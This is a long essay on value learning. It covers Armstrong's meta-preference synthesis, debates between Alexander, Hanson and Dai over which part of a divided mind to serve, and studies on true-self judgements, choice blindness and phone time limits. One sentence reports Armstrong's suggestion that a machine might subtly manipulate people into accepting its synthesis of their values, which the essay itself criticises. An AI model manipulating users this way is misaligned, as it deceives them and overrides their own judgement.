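In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), Armstrong let higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, mainly because it was unclear how to weigh the levels against each other. He illustrated the levels with dessert. Most people think their choice between two desserts should not depend on whether a third is available. But a polite guest takes the second-largest slice of cake, so her choice depends on the largest slice, even though she doesn't take it. A still higher preference can approve of this exception.

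By 2019 Armstrong no longer held that meta-preferences should automatically take precedence over other preferences. A meta-preference can be very weak, such as a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour, and he saw no reason why it should overrule a strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. Under his procedure, Huck's sympathy for Jim would lose some weight because Huck disapproves of it, but it could still prevail, depending on how strongly Huck wished to do his duty. That wish was strong enough that he set out in the canoe to turn Jim in.

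Armstrong also worries that meta-preferences push people towards values that are too simple, because it is easy to make preferences consistent by having very few of them. He told the Future of Life Institute about an imaginary version of himself who keeps wishing to be more compassionate. This man comes to value insects as much as humans, then rocks as much as humans, and finally gets rid of humans because they damage mountains. Each version of him wanted to become the next. Armstrong therefore wants the synthesis to stay fairly close to what the person wants now, and he rejects Coherent Extrapolated Volition as a direct source of the person's preferences, though the person may have a meta-preference in favour of it.

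Meta-preferences can still have a large effect. By default, the procedure does not favour long-term preferences, so a desire to be thin has no priority over a desire for cake. If the person thinks long-term preferences should count for more, as many people do, the machine gives them more weight. Strong views about the method can also change the method itself.

One reader objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong replied that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. That would help Huck, but somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible, and Huck would not have thought his own were. The procedure also removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but it does little about other bad values. If Harriet enjoys her colleague's suffering and only mildly wishes she didn't, her utility function will include some sadism.

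### Meta-preferences about themselves

The procedure can reach an answer only if each meta-preference is about preferences below it, but some are about themselves. For example, a person may prefer that simple preferences count for more, which is itself a simple preference. If it has a weight of 2 and raises the weight of every simple preference by half, it raises its own weight to 3, then to 4.5, and so on without limit. A wish for one's values to be complex may instead lower its own weight, because the wish is simple.

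The 2018 post handles loops by having the machine process the preferences in every possible order and average the results. That gives an answer, but there is no particular reason to think the average is what the person wants. The 2019 agenda requires an ordering and leaves the self-contradictory cases unsolved.

Armstrong worries more about a more ordinary form of self-reference, which is that people don't like being told what they want. Suppose the machine tells the woman that, all things considered, she prefers 43 minutes of the feed. She may reject this because a machine said it, and she might equally have rejected 30 or 60. Armstrong expects people to reject almost any synthesis of their values they are handed, and he has no way to include this reaction in the synthesis. He suggests letting them help construct it. He also suggests that a machine with a safe enough result might subtly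 manipulate them into accepting it, but that would override a preference the procedure was supposed to respect.

### Whether there is anything to find

One reader of *One-step hypothetical preferences* raised a more basic doubt about the first step, arguing that nothing in the human mind is a preference and that people use the word to describe patterns in what they do. The reader added that someone can prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow. Armstrong answered that such a preference depends on circumstances. This answer explains the fruit example, but if every change of mind reveals another condition, the list of conditions may grow as long as a record of everything the person has ever chosen.

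Another reader argued that preferences exist only in a model of a person. People are collections of atoms, and different models can describe them equally well at different levels of detail. Once designers choose a model and a learning method, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. On this view, a machine should try to model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong replied that people lack consistent preferences, and that the machine should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

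The suggestion has some appeal because it explains why the anti-rational model of the woman is wrong. She would not recognise herself in it. But it gives endorsement back much of the authority that Armstrong took from it. Huck wants others to see him as a boy who knows his duty and is too weak to do it. A machine that modelled him as he wished would treat his sympathy as a fault before it had assigned any weights.

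Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, thinks the proposal specifies too much by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, he compares it to early image recognition, where researchers designed the features a program should look for. Large models with more computing power eventually did better without hand-designed features. He suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in extracting partial preferences, since the machine must also recover the mental model behind each one. He also distrusts the use of meta-preferences, because people often propose principles for combining their values that would be disastrous if anyone followed them.

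Armstrong answers the comparison by noting that image-recognition researchers can check whether a program has labelled a picture correctly. Nobody has a correct version of the woman's utility function to check the machine's against, so more data will not help anyone see that the machine has simplified her too much. This is a good reason to build in some protections, but it does not answer Steiner's point about bad principles. The procedure handles those only by giving other preferences enough weight to counter them.

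### Generalising without solving philosophy

The agenda originally said that standard machine learning could already turn partial preferences into full ones. One reader said that he values positive conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Applying his preference to every possible future would require a way to tell, and grouping similar preferences would not provide one. People try to settle such questions by doing philosophy, so he thought designers might first have to understand how philosophy works and teach it to a machine.

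Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning was not ready for this, but he placed the difficulty in the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to, which doesn't make it easier. Steiner gives a simpler example of the same kind. At present, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep their organs in a particular state will make much the same choices. If technology allowed people to replace their organs, the first might be glad to become a cyborg and the second would refuse. Even a full record of their past choices might not show which of the two a machine is serving.

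This matters little for the woman's evenings, since sleep is well defined for both her and the machine. It matters much more for the powerful AI Armstrong had in mind, which he says should avoid futures in which people's moral categories break down.

Nobody seems to have built a system that carries out the whole procedure for a human. Armstrong couldn't find a suitable machine-learning agent for his toy model, so he made up the robot and its weights. The example therefore shows how the arithmetic works but not how to extract preferences from a mind. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on an AI research podcast, he was working on how a machine's goals should change as its understanding of the world changes. He warns there that an AI would go badly wrong if its model of the world improved but its goals were still defined in the old terms.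 This work continues the generalisation step but doesn't settle how much a person's disapproval should reduce a preference's weight.

### Preferences as products of reasons

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right starting point. They criticise a set of assumptions they call preferentism: that people roughly act to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. On this view, a preference is evidence of what someone values, but it may be poor evidence without the reasons behind it.

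A weight of 6 for scrolling, for instance, would not show that the woman wants the feed on Sundays for her cousins' news. Armstrong's procedure could recover some of this information by examining the mental model behind each preference, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

They disagree more clearly about whether to put all of a person's preferences on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. They suggest representing preferences with several separate scores, or with ranges, so that a machine does not have to rank everything. If scrolling had a weight somewhere between 3 and 6, and sleep between 4 and 5, the machine would have no ranking to act on and could leave the choice to the woman. Armstrong wants a single utility function because he thinks preferences without one tend to drift, and because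 someone who trades in a circle loses value for nothing. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite arguments that an agent can avoid such losses without a utility function. If those arguments are right, a machine has less reason to force her reading, sleep and family onto one scale.

They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would try to be a good assistant rather than maximise anyone's preferences. A good assistant might remind the woman of her limit at thirty minutes and then accept her answer, without first calculating what she values overall. People who disagree about whether the desire to scroll is really hers could still agree on that standard. They would find it harder to agree on what the assistant should do if she gave the same answer every night and regretted it every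 morning.

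## Which part of a divided mind a learning system should serve

The woman wants to keep scrolling at night, but at breakfast she wishes she had stopped. Caplan would go by what she wants at night, while most of his critics would go by what she wishes in the morning. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, a 2009 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander (then writing as Yvain) argued that the two camps agree on the facts.

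Alexander called their positions the cynical and the naive theories of akrasia. On the naive theory, a drinker really wants to stop, but something unconscious takes control of his actions. On the cynical theory, he really wants to drink, and his conscious mind misleads him about it. On both theories, his conscious mind controls what he says and the rest of his mind controls what he does. Alexander concluded that the only difference is which part of the mind each theory's supporters call real and sympathise with.

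This works only if the drinker believes what he says. Alexander thought drinkers usually do, because people also fight such habits in private. He supposed that they deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, though a reader objected that little evidence supports this hypothesis. A cynic who accepts self-deception agrees with the naive theory about the facts, but Caplan does not, because he doubts that most complaints about self-control reflect any inner conflict.

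Which side of a divided mind we call real affects what counts as helping. Alexander's example is a wealthy environmentalist who supports higher taxes for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her SUV. On the naive theory, a machine that booked her a test drive in an electric car would be helping her, while on the cynical theory it would be nagging. One reader denied that she was in conflict, because her own car makes no noticeable difference to the climate, so she can consistently want a rule that binds everyone and keep driving until there is one. A learner that took every gap between words and conduct as evidence of a divided mind would misread her.

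### The case for the conscious mind

Alexander called the theories equivalent but then sided with the naive one. He wrote that conscious minds are "potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden" (qualia are subjective experiences), and that unconscious minds are none of these. Hanson, an economist and a colleague of Caplan's, asked why anyone should believe that.

Alexander expanded his argument in the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. He defined his conscious self as the source of his verbal thoughts and of what he would do with unlimited willpower. Whatever stopped him from doing it was unconscious. He argued that this unconscious part had no experiences, because any experiences of his would belong to the conscious part by definition, and he thought only aware beings deserve moral consideration. He also considered the unconscious part irrational,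 because it made him want to flee haunted mansions even though he knew there were no ghosts, and morally crude, because it made him care more about one photogenic American than about a starving Ethiopian.

He admitted to a bias. He has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he described an urge to close a door eighty-two times, which would leave him uncomfortable for the rest of the day if he resisted it. He saw no reason to respect a faulty brain circuit as much as he respected himself, and his other unconscious urges seemed to him more like the urge to close the door than like anything rational.

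Hanson replied that the only testimony that the conscious mind is superior comes from the conscious mind itself. Alexander answered that anyone could dismiss any belief this way, including the belief that creationists are wrong about evolution. His answer is fair for ghosts, because he can check whether a house is haunted in ways that don't depend on which part of his mind he trusts, but there is no similar check on how much an Ethiopian's life should count compared with an American's. Hanson also wanted a comparison between the two systems, and a list of the unconscious mind's mistakes does not provide one. A list for Arpaly's chemistry student would instead show mistakes made by her considered judgement.

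The answer also depends largely on how the conscious self is defined. If it is whatever a person would follow with unlimited willpower, it already includes her wishes about which desires to act on, and siding with it means adopting the endorsement view. Another commenter rejected the division altogether. In this commenter's view, the drinker prefers to drink and also prefers that people not think he does, and saying one thing while doing another is the best way he has found to satisfy both preferences.

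### Hanson's compromise

Hanson said Alexander was mistaken to take him for a cynic. He wanted people to find a compromise between the conflicting parts of themselves. He had argued for this at a meetup of the forum's readers, where everyone he spoke to preferred "vigilant internal war".

Hanson's post *Resolving Your Hypocrisy* compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department. The department tells noble stories about what the company does and can occasionally warn the boss that something will look bad, but profit drives most decisions. Hanson thought that people who notice their own hypocrisy can either live up to their ideals or admit that they care less about them than they believed. He expected honest people mostly to do the second. Yudkowsky objected that his ideals were still the ones he had chosen, even if other pressures in his mind sometimes caused his actions,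 and that he now had to enforce that choice.

The case for compromise rests on Hanson's general principle that "every side can expect to get more of what it wants" from deals than from all-out conflict (quoted by Caplan in Econlib, 2009). Caplan asked whether some parties might be better at conflict than at dealing, and pointed out that one willing party is enough to start a conflict. In discussing the principle, Hanson accepted that parties sometimes can't enforce a deal that would benefit them all.

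Agreements between parts of one mind are hard to enforce. In 2011 Alexander compared bargaining with the unconscious to offering tornadoes some empty villages to destroy if they would leave the real ones alone. He argued that the unconscious does not understand promises and will keep seeking reward regardless of any supposed agreement. One of his readers, who switched every few months between an ambitious self and a withdrawn one, had tried written contracts between the two but abandoned them within days.

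If a machine reliably gives the woman thirty minutes of the feed and then closes it, the arrangement doesn't depend on her urge staying within the agreed limit. Alexander would not have objected to that. He noted that foresters let some fires burn because total suppression leaves fuel for worse ones. Allowing the urge some time can be practical in the same way, without implying that the urge is owed fair treatment.

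Alexander had asked Hanson whether he meant that people owe their unconscious desires some respect, as they owe it to a friend, or just that they would get more of what they consciously want by making peace with those desires. A commenter on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* defended the second idea, arguing that an urge usually serves something the person wants or once wanted, and that she can change it only by finding out what that is and getting it some other way. Alexander did not object to this as a technique. But it gives a machine no reason to serve the urge for its own sake, whereas a fair compromise between conscious and unconscious desires would.

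### Dai's toy agent

The computer engineer Wei Dai applied the dispute to value learning. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Dai, 2009) describes an imaginary agent as a test for anyone who hopes to extract people's preferences and make them consistent. The agent has two parts. The master, which stands for the unconscious parts of a mind, wants health, sex, status and power, and those goals never change. The slave, which stands for the conscious parts, wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

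The slave chooses everything the agent does and says. The master can only reward it with pleasure, punish it with pain, or change its values directly. For example, the master might make the slave obsessed with number theory because a mathematician can win status. If politics later looks more promising, the slave suddenly comes to see abstract mathematics as a waste of time, and it never learns why because it is unaware of the master.

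This explains some familiar things about people. The agent says it loves mathematics for its own sake, and it is telling the truth. It can seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and lose interest in altruism once its power is secure. It wants pleasure but refuses to be wired up to a machine that would supply pleasure constantly, and it can't quite say why. (The master gave it that aversion, since someone in such a machine has little chance of status or sex.)

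The model leaves out akrasia, since the slave always does what it thinks best and never lapses as the woman does at eleven at night. The slave could be wholehearted about number theory, and by Frankfurt's test, which ignores where a desire came from, that love would be its own. The dispute is now about whether passing the test is enough.

Dai considers three answers to whose preferences a machine should extract. They lead it to treat the agent quite differently.

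| Whose preferences | While the agent loves number theory | After its turn to politics |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's as a single whole, which makes the master's goals the real ones | Helps it become a famous mathematician, whether or not it cares about the theorems that make it famous | Helps it win office, and might have suggested the change earlier |
| The slave's alone | Helps it prove the theorems it loves, however obscure | Helps with its new causes, or holds it to the old ones if the machine extracted its values earlier |
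| A compromise between the two | Looks for theorems that it loves and that will also win it admirers | Looks for causes that will also bring it power |

The argument for treating the agent as a whole is that every mind contains parts with narrow tasks. Such a part seems to want its task for its own sake when looked at alone, but nobody counts the task among the mind's true preferences. The slave might be another such part. But it is supposed to be the conscious part, which Alexander thought decisive, and it runs the agent from day to day.

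If a system serves only the slave, the result depends on when it learns the slave's values. This element of chance seemed wrong to Dai. One commenter disagreed, because people fall in love partly by chance and, on reflection, still want the person they love. That is a good reply for an attachment that lasts, but it is less convincing for a machine that acts for decades on what it learned in one week, especially if it helps the agent gain office to serve altruistic aims that the agent then loses.

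Another reader imagined the agent as a boy. If a machine had served his conscious values, he would have kept liking sweets and video games and thinking girls were icky. A third answered that he was glad to have changed, but that for the boy he used to be, the change was a disaster close to death. Both readers describe ordinary growing up, which a machine would prevent if it blocked every change the slave did not ask for.

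A compromise needs numbers. Suppose each part scores three careers out of ten.

| Career | Slave, while it loves number theory | Master | Sum | Slave, after the master changes its values | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure number theory | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| A famous unsolved problem | 7 | 7 | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| Politics | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

If the machine weights both parts equally, it steers the agent to the famous problem, which suits both fairly well. But if the master first alters the slave so that it wants politics too, the same rule gives the master everything it wants. One part can change what the other wants, so the two are not independent.

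Hanson's explanation of compromise, in the comments on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, supports the same conclusion. The master is slow and imprecise, and the slave suffers because it can't foresee changes in its own values. He therefore suggested that the slave hold values closer to the master's, so that they need changing less often. He saw a drawback, since high-minded talk wins allies and a more unified agent would have to be more honest. Life would certainly be calmer under this arrangement, but the slave would have to do nearly all the adjusting.

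Dai then asked whether the slave would have a duty to respect the master's preferences if it could take over completely, for instance by building a powerful AI with values of its choosing. Hanson replied that human minds are not built to let either part function without the other, and that he could hardly form a reliable opinion about a complete redesign. So his compromise covers daily life but leaves open the case of a complete takeover, which matters most for a value-learning machine.

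Yudkowsky doubted that there was any master to respect. He thought people were more like slaves whose masters are dead, pushed around by "the random twitching of their mad, dreaming remnants". In his view, nothing with coherent goals controls people, and the remaining influences make surprisingly little sense outside the environment in which humans evolved. Dai answered that he had meant the unconscious parts of a mind, not evolution. But the objection also applies to those parts. If they have no stable goals, a learning system can neither serve them nor find a compromise between them and the conscious mind.

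### Would it mind being removed?

Alexander's 2011 posts include a relevant test. He is on a diet and feels an urge to eat a cookie in front of him. But if instead there were a red button that would teleport a cookie from the shop into his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. If a green button would remove his craving for cookies, he would press it without hesitation. And if someone took the cookie away and distracted him, he wouldn't be annoyed later that he had missed it.

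A boy called Timmy wants to be an astronaut and would press a button that made him one. He would refuse a button that removed the wish, because then he would never go to space, and he would be angry if a distraction made him miss the application deadline. Alexander concluded that Timmy has a preference, while the dieter has only a tendency, like a river's tendency to run downhill. He therefore saw nothing in the dieter to bargain with.

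One of his readers objected that a person who wants heroin doesn't rely on whatever worked last time and will invent new ways to get it. The craving therefore steers the addict towards heroin even as circumstances change, which the urge for a cookie supposedly doesn't do. Another participant defended the rest of the test by saying that he would gladly press a button to remove a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved, but would never do that with a desire for peace on earth.

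One procrastinator's experience undermined that part too. He hated procrastinating, but he shied away from trying the cures he read about "out of fear they might actually work", because at some level, he explained, he wanted to waste time online. By Alexander's test, his procrastination looks like a preference, since he avoids what might end it. Alexander conceded in the discussion that his model was too simplistic.

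Timing was also a problem. One reader said that browsing a favourite website felt like an intrusion when he had a job interview to prepare for, but was welcome once the interview was over. Similarly, the woman with the feed would press a button that ended her scrolling at thirty minutes, but she might refuse one that removed all interest in her cousins' news.

The test is still useful because it distinguishes the desire for a cookie from the desire to be an astronaut without anyone having to say which part of the mind is conscious. But it has to allow for desires that fall in between, and for people who would press a button to change a desire but wouldn't take a six-week course to do it.

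### Wanting, liking and approving

In another post from 2011, Alexander separated three things that people lump together when they talk about preferences. Wanting is being motivated to do something, liking is enjoying it, and approving is thinking about it in a way that fits one's picture of oneself. He found examples of every combination of the three.

| Wants it | Likes it | Approves of it | Alexander's example |
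|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Being in love |
| Yes | Yes | No | Heroin, for an addict who enjoys it and wishes he weren't addicted |
| Yes | No | Yes | Disc golf, which he played every day and found infuriating |
| Yes | No | No | Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoyed it but felt she had to have it |
| No | Yes | Yes | Reading non-fiction, which he enjoyed but rarely got round to |
| No | No | Yes | Working in a soup kitchen |
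| No | Yes | No | Heroin, for someone who has never taken it |
| No | No | No | Being tortured |

A machine that learned only from conduct could not distinguish the disc golf from the coffee, and it would seldom offer him the non-fiction. For the woman, the division adds a fact that the contest between night and morning left out, which is whether she enjoys the second hour of the feed. If she does, her disapproval conflicts with something good. If she stopped enjoying it after twenty minutes and keeps going, like the friend with the coffee, only the wanting is left, and she loses very little by closing the app. Liking can't decide every case, though, because Alexander would have been furious if someone had taken away his disc golf on the grounds that he never seemed to enjoy it.

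Alexander argued that approval motivates people only mildly. It is enough to control speech, verbal thought or the movement of an arm, which take almost no effort, but it is often too weak to make them do something hard. He can therefore easily tell his friends that he will learn Swahili, and may then fail to study it. But the announcement gives him a new motive to study, because he will look foolish if he doesn't. A shopper who freezes her credit cards in a block of ice also uses an easy action at a calm moment to control a harder one later.

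Pressing a button takes no effort, so the green button mainly measures what a person approves of, and approved desires predictably do well. The procrastinator's cures required work, and his disapproval of wasting time was too weak to make him do it. Alexander concluded that if powerful machines carried out whatever people typed, the things people approve of would finally prevail over the things they merely want.

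The choice of interface matters because a system that the woman instructs in words will mostly serve what she approves of, while a feed that learns from her scrolling will mostly serve what she wants. An engineer can decide between the two without noticing, just by choosing what to record.

### Taking sides

The participants made progress on the factual part of the dispute. Alexander had described the mind as divided into conscious and unconscious parts. A reader pointed out that there is no single unconscious, only many processes that can be conscious at one moment and not at the next, and that people correct their moral principles when they have an unexplained feeling that something is wrong. Alexander agreed that "ego-syntonic" and "ego-dystonic" were better terms. A brain therefore probably does not contain two distinct parties for a machine to represent.

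The new terms do not make the favoured side more impartial. In another post on ego-syntonic thoughts, Alexander suggested that disowning a desire can help a person's reputation, much as Caplan had said of the drinker. Byrnes later traced many ego-syntonic desires to a drive for approval. The reader with the two selves found that whichever self was in charge could make itself look like the other's victim.

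A machine could not learn which desires to serve from more facts of this kind. Two people could agree about everything that happens in the woman's head between eleven and midnight and still disagree about whether to close the app. Alexander acknowledged in 2011 that he was taking a side. He explained that his thoughts and the words he was typing were allied with the side he was defending, and that he intended to honour the alliance. He also gave reasons, such as the example of a door he felt he had to close eighty-two times, but these mainly persuade people who already judge a desire by whether they can defend it.

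People who design value-learning systems are in the same position. One commenter on *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* observed that since "we are the slave and we are designing the AI", whatever the designers choose will express the slave's preferences, including any consideration the slave decides to show the master. A system will give weight to the woman's urge to scroll only if someone who disapproves of the urge, or at least isn't feeling it at the time, includes it in the specification.

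## Experiments on whether stated endorsement is reliable

A designer who decides to serve what the woman approves of could find out what that is by asking her, or by asking other people which of her desires are really hers. Psychologists have found problems with both methods. Economists have tested whether people who complain about their habits will give anything up to change them, and many will.

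### Judging which desires are someone else's own

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 undergraduates a story about a man called Jim. Some read that Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. The others read a version loosely modelled on Huck's story, in which Jim believes in discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and acts on it. In both versions, Jim wishes he could stop feeling the pull.

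The students were more inclined to agree that Jim "actually values" what he is drawn to when it was equality than when it was discrimination. Their average ratings were 4.41 and 6.63, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). On the endorsement view, he does not value what he is drawn to in either story. The students also thought that Jim's true self, the person he is deep down, was more drawn to equality (4.07) than to discrimination (5.63). Their ratings of his feelings and conscious beliefs hardly differed between the stories, so they understood that he had the same kind of conflict in both.

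The gap of 2.2 points is large for a nine-point scale. But 4.41 is close to the midpoint, so on average the students leaned only slightly towards agreeing that the second Jim valued equality. They leaned more clearly against the claim that the first Jim valued discrimination.

Newman and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements about weakness of will. They told 139 adults about an assassin or a robber who acts against his own decision. In one version, the assassin decides to quit but kills again for the money. In the other, he decides to carry on but quits because killing feels wrong. Both are akrasia as philosophers usually define it, but participants gave an average rating for weakness of will of 5.73 when the man did wrong and 2.74 when he did right.

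These results make some of the philosophical examples less persuasive. Frankfurt's unwilling addict and Watson's mother both disown a desire that is also harmful. Readers who agree that the mother does not value drowning her child may be reacting to how terrible that would be, and would perhaps react the same way if she endorsed it. Huck's case has a similar weakness, because the desire he disowns is good and readers may think he values acting on it for that reason. The experiments therefore weaken some of the support for both the endorsement view and the whole-mind view, but they don't support another view.

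Later work supports the basic finding. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (2025), Lee and Feldman repeated two experiments from "Value Judgments and the True Self" (Newman, Bloom and Knobe, 2014), which also contains the story of Mark. The original experiments had 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman recruited 803 Americans online and registered their plans in advance.

In the first experiment, participants read about people who had changed for the better or for the worse. They chose whether each change came from the person's true self or from a "surface self" made up of things learned from others. The true self was chosen by 65 percent when someone overcame alcoholism and by 35 percent when someone became an alcoholic. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of the four good changes and 2.1 of the four bad ones to the true self, so they often saw bad behaviour as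 part of who someone is, but less readily than good behaviour. There were exceptions, such as a boss, for whom more participants chose the true self when the change was for the worse.

The second experiment used changes in a person that either liberals or conservatives would welcome more. The liberal changes included becoming more generous and accepting that the climate is warming, and the conservative ones included becoming religious or patriotic. Participants rated each change on a nine-point scale for how much it showed the person's true self emerging.

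| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

By a standard measure of effect size, the influence of politics was much stronger than in the original experiment, at 0.35 against 0.04.

Suppose a company hires people to label which of its users' desires are really theirs, and trains a model on the labels. If the labellers behaved like these participants, a user who had become religious would score about 4.9 with a liberal panel, about 6.6 with a conservative one, and about 5.5 with a panel that had the study's mix of the two. The score would depend heavily on whom the company hired, even though it would look like a fact about the user. Hiring more people would not solve this, because a moral view shared by most of the panel does not average out. The trained model would probably learn the panel's morals too,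 and developers who agreed with the panel might never notice.

Liberals and conservatives disagreed about the same changes, so the labellers cannot all have been detecting what was there, even if, as a defender might argue, people really are good deep down. The experiments show that an outsider's confidence about what Jim or anyone else values is weak evidence, especially when the outsider approves of the answer, but they do not show what any of these people value.

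People judge their own true selves even more favorably than other people's. Participants in Lee and Feldman's study rated the moral goodness of their own true self at 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average person's at 72. If a machine asks the woman which of her desires is the real her, she may name the one she thinks is better. It would probably learn more by asking whether she would mind if a desire faded.

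### Defending answers one did not give

A person can also be wrong about which answer she gave a few minutes ago. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 volunteers in a park to fill in a survey, rating twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

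When a volunteer turned over the first page on the rigged clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board and came away, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked the volunteer to turn back, read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the reverse of what the volunteer had meant.

Volunteers corrected 47 percent of the reversed answers, on a generous count that includes people who said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. About 69 percent of volunteers left at least one reversal uncorrected. Many then argued for the reversed answer, and 53 percent did so at least once clearly enough that three independent raters all judged them to hold the opposite view from their original answer. Hall and colleagues call this choice blindness. The experimenters offered no arguments of their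 own, set no time limit and promised not to judge anyone's opinions.

People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

The same group had earlier found choice blindness in judgements of taste and smell, using jam and tea. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated the effect in many areas. Two later studies tested for it in politics. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, conducted in Argentina, began with 56 people, 48 of whom accepted at least one altered answer. *Depolarizing American voters* describes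 two experiments in the United States with very different rates of correction.

| Experiment | What the experimenters altered | Altered answers that people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, first group | Moral principles, on paper | 44% |
| Hall and colleagues, second group | Current moral issues, on paper | 50% |
| Argentina, first experiment | Political answers | 40% |
| United States, first experiment | Political attitudes, on paper | 12% |
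| United States, second experiment | Political attitudes, on a computer | 41% |

One possible reason for the gap between the American experiments is that people treat their own answer sheet as evidence about what they think. Nobody expects ink on paper to change, but everyone has seen a computer go wrong. Suppose someone remembers opposing surveillance, with odds of 9 to 1, and then sees a sheet on which she supports it. If $e$ is the chance that the sheet is wrong, the odds that she opposes surveillance become

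$$9\times\frac{e}{1-e}.$$

With paper, she might put $e$ at 0.02. The odds then fall to about 0.18, so she concludes that she probably supports surveillance after all. With a computer, she might put $e$ at 0.2. The odds are then 2.25, so she says there has been a mistake. These numbers are invented, and the American experiments also differed in their instructions and in how many answers the experimenters altered. But the explanation fits Wentworth and Lorell's view that people can be wrong about their own values.

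These results challenge the judgement view most, because Watson relied on what a person would say in a cool moment. A quiet conversation in a park is about as calm a setting as a researcher could arrange, yet many volunteers gave fluent reasons for a principle they had just rejected. Being able to defend an answer is therefore poor evidence that it was one's own. The endorsement view has a similar problem if it relies on a single statement of approval.

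A machine can make this worse by including its guess in the question. If it tells the woman that she seems to want ninety minutes of the feed and asks her to confirm, she may agree and explain why, though she might have said thirty in answer to an open question. A learner should therefore ask before it shows its guess, and repeat the question on several days.

These results support the conduct view less than they might seem to, because people in the jam and tea experiments had made real choices, yet often accepted something they had not chosen and explained why they liked it. Missing a reversal also does not prove that a person had no opinion. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half of Sweden's population has no real views on the main moral questions of the day.

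Some attitudes may be harder to reverse. In Argentina, none of the participants who named a presidential candidate at the start had switched to another by the end, even though most had accepted some altered answer. People have usually thought about their vote and discussed it with friends. The woman's wish to scroll less may be similar, since she has had the same regret on many mornings. But this is only a guess, because the studies tested opinions about public matters, not desires about one's own desires.

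### Limits people set for themselves

If regret is only talk, as Caplan suspects much of it is, we would expect people to ignore a tool that locks them out of their apps. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues tests this well. It recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Sixty percent of participants got a tool for setting time limits, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Most people who reached a limit either had to wait for more time or could get no more that day.

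Nobody paid participants to set limits. Even so, 78 percent of those who had the tool still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks of the twelve. Their use of the six kinds of app was 16 percent lower than in the comparison group, and most of the effect remained in the final week. When the researchers asked people to choose between keeping the tool and taking money, 58 percent would give up at least some money, and a fifth would give up more than ten dollars. (Only a tiny share of participants actually received what they chose, though the survey did not tell them how small the share was.)

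People who reported more interest in cutting down also tended to set tighter limits and put a higher price on the tool. Interest professed only to make a good impression should not predict such behavior, at least not for twelve weeks.

Caplan could still find some support for his view in the same data. The limits people set would have cut their earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because people gave themselves extra time when they reached a limit. About 12 of those 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. The surveys had also encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers expect the tool alone would have reduced use by less.

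In a second part of the experiment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. By Caplan's test, most of this use was not compulsive, because a small incentive changed it. But the researchers had also asked people to compare this bonus with a fixed payment, and 24 percent said they wanted the bonus to give themselves a reason to use their phones less, even if they might end up with less money. Someone content with her use would have no reason to give up money for an incentive to reduce it.

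People were also fairly good at predicting their own behaviour. After the survey reminded them of their recent use, those with neither the tool nor the bonus underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4 percent.

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use takes more assumptions than the measured 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues assume that the limits remove self-control problems completely, which they consider conservative, and then allow for habit. In their model, using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Over the long run, her use $x$ settles at

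$$x=x_0+kx,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{x_0}{1-k},$$

where $x_0$ is what she would use without any habit, and $k$ is the share of her usual use that habit adds. Anything that lowers $x_0$ therefore has a larger effect in the long run. Going from 22 minutes to the 48 in their main estimate corresponds to a $k$ of roughly 0.54. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day at the start, and 48 minutes is 31 percent of that.

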